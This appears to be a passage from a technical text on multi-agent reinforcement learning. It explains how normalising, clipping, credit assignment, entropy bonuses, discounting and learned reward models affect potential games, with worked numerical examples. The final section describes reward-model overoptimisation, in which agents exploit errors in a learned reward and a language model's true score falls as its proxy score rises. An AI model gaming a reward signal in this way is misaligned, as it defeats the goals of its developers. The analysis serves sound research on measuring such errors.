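Multiplying one agent's rewards by a positive constant turns an exact potential into a weighted one, as in the coordination game with two units. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that, among transformations that act on each payoff separately, only those that multiply each agent's payoffs by a positive constant and add dummy terms preserve the equilibria of every one-shot game.

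Normalising each agent's returns removes differences in units. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) subtracts the agent's mean return and divides by its standard deviation, and proves that this makes ordinary policy-gradient learning unaffected by any positive rescaling or constant shift of the returns. The standard deviation changes during training, but a weighted potential still works because its weights can account for the changing scale. Adding a constant to every step's reward is less safe if agents can end a run early, because a positive constant rewards them for continuing.

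Normalisation is more complicated when language models with different roles work on many problems. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026), every role receives the same reward for a completed run, and the algorithm normalises it over eight runs, separately for each problem and role. If each role acts once per run, all roles still have the same normalised reward. If some roles act more often in certain runs, the standard deviations of their rewards can differ, and the roles may then weight the problems differently from one another, which can eliminate the common potential.

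Even when the agents share the same normalised reward, the potential may still differ from the team's success rate. If each run either passes or fails and the groups are large, dividing by the standard deviation makes the agents increase the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the problems, where $p$ is the team's chance of passing each one. Compared with the average success rate, this objective gives more weight to problems that the team almost always passes or almost always fails.

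*Dr. MAS* (2026) compared normalisation methods on a search task in which the agents used separate language models. Sharing one mean and standard deviation across agents performed poorly. Giving each agent its own standard deviation helped more than giving it its own mean, and giving it both worked best. These results show how reliably the agents learn but don't establish whether they have a potential.

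Clipping limits each reward to a range such as −1 to 1. It can destroy all three kinds of potential, even in a tiny game.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Original payoffs | Exact potential | Payoffs clipped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up, left | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| down, left | 1, 3 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| down, right | 0, 2 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| up, right | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The moves down the table and back to the top originally change the mover's reward by 1, −1, 0 and 0. After clipping, agent 2 no longer loses by switching from left to right, so the changes are 1, 0, 0 and 0. These moves form a weak improvement cycle, so the clipped game does not have even an ordinal potential.

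Over several steps, clipping can also reverse preferences. An agent that prefers one reward of 10 to three rewards of 1 will choose the three small ones if rewards are clipped to a maximum of 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes this as optimising how often rewards arrive instead of their sum.

### Dividing credit for a team's result

Developers sometimes replace a shared team reward with an estimate of each agent's contribution. The difference rewards described earlier keep the team reward as the potential in a one-shot game, but they don't always add up to the team's result. In a three-agent example from Garrido-Merchán, the team produces 14 and the difference rewards total 15. The Shapley value avoids this mismatch by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join.

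For two agents with default actions $c_1$ and $c_2$ and team reward $u$, Shapley rewards have the exact potential

$$\phi(a_1,a_2) = \tfrac12\left[u(a_1,a_2) + u(a_1,c_2) + u(c_1,a_2)\right].$$

The potential $\phi$ can peak at a different outcome from $u$. Suppose a site is worth 1 to a team if at least one of two robots visits it, and each visit costs the team 0.4. The team gets 0.6 from one visit and 0.2 from two. If staying away is the default, $\phi$ is 0.6 for one visit and 0.7 for two, so both robots go. The robots' rewards sum to the team's payoff and have an exact potential, but they lead the team to a payoff of 0.2 instead of 0.6.

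### Entropy bonuses and discount factors

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for keeping its policy random, which encourages exploration. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) studies such bonuses in one-shot games. In these games, one agent's action doesn't affect the randomness of the others' policies, so adding all the agents' bonuses to the original potential gives a new exact potential.

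When states change, the existence of an exact potential can depend on who receives the entropy bonus. Guo and colleagues reward every agent for the total entropy of all the policies. This term is the same for every agent, so it leaves the gap unchanged. If each agent is rewarded only for its own randomness, an exact potential may no longer exist. Suppose there are no other rewards, and agent 1 decides whether play moves permanently to state A or state B. Agent 2 can randomise between two actions only in A. With a bonus of 0.01 times the entropy and $\gamma = 0.99$, agent 2 gains about 0.69 from randomising there if agent 1 picks A and nothing if it picks B. If agent 1 never randomises, it gains nothing from either choice, so the cross-effects differ and no exact potential exists.

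If the game had an exact potential before the bonus was added, the gap afterwards is at most the largest bonus per step divided by $1-\gamma$. When every agent has two actions, the largest bonus per step is 0.69.

Agents that receive identical rewards at every step can still have opposing incentives if their discount factors differ. Suppose two agents each show heads or tails. If they match, both receive 1 immediately. If they differ, both receive 1.5 one step later. An agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ values the later reward at 0.75 and prefers to match, while one with $\gamma = 0.9$ values it at 1.35 and prefers to differ. The game between them is a form of matching pennies, which has no ordinal potential.

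### Learned reward models

When the intended reward is hard to write down, developers often train a model to predict rewards from examples, such as human judgements. If one model scores the team and every agent receives that score, the training game has an exact potential no matter how inaccurate the model is. If the model scores agents separately, its errors can differ between them. A tester can bound the agent-specific part of these errors.

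1. Collect states and combinations of actions for which trusted rewards are available.
2. Subtract the trusted reward from the model's score for each agent.
3. For each case, take half the difference between the largest and smallest of these errors. Let κ be the highest value found.

If the bound κ holds for every state and combination of actions, the model changes α by at most $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, because the midpoint of the agents' errors can be treated as a common error, which does not affect α. Suppose all the errors lie between −0.3 and 0.3, but no two agents' errors differ by more than 0.04. Then κ is 0.02, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the model changes α by at most 0.4. Regret can change much more, because common errors affect it too. An agent with no profitable deviation under the model's scores could still gain up to 6 in true reward by deviating.

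A sample can miss a reward model's largest errors, and training tends to push an agent towards them, because an agent that maximises the model's score favours behaviour that the model scores too highly. If 100 policies are equally good and their estimated returns have independent, normally distributed errors, the policy with the highest estimate is overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed this effect with language models in 2022. As they trained a language model harder against a learned reward, its score on that reward kept rising, but its score on the reference reward, which the learned reward was trained to imitate, rose at first and then fell.

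Each agent can exploit errors in its own scores, and its new behaviour can lead the others into states the sample didn't cover. Suppose the agent-specific error is at most 0.01 in familiar states but can reach 1 in rare ones. If play spends 0.1% of its discounted time in the rare states, the possible mismatch on a deviation is about 0.22 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If training raises that share to 20%, the possible mismatch is about 4.2. The tester should therefore measure the errors again after training, both on the agents' final behaviour and on the best deviation further training can find for each agent.
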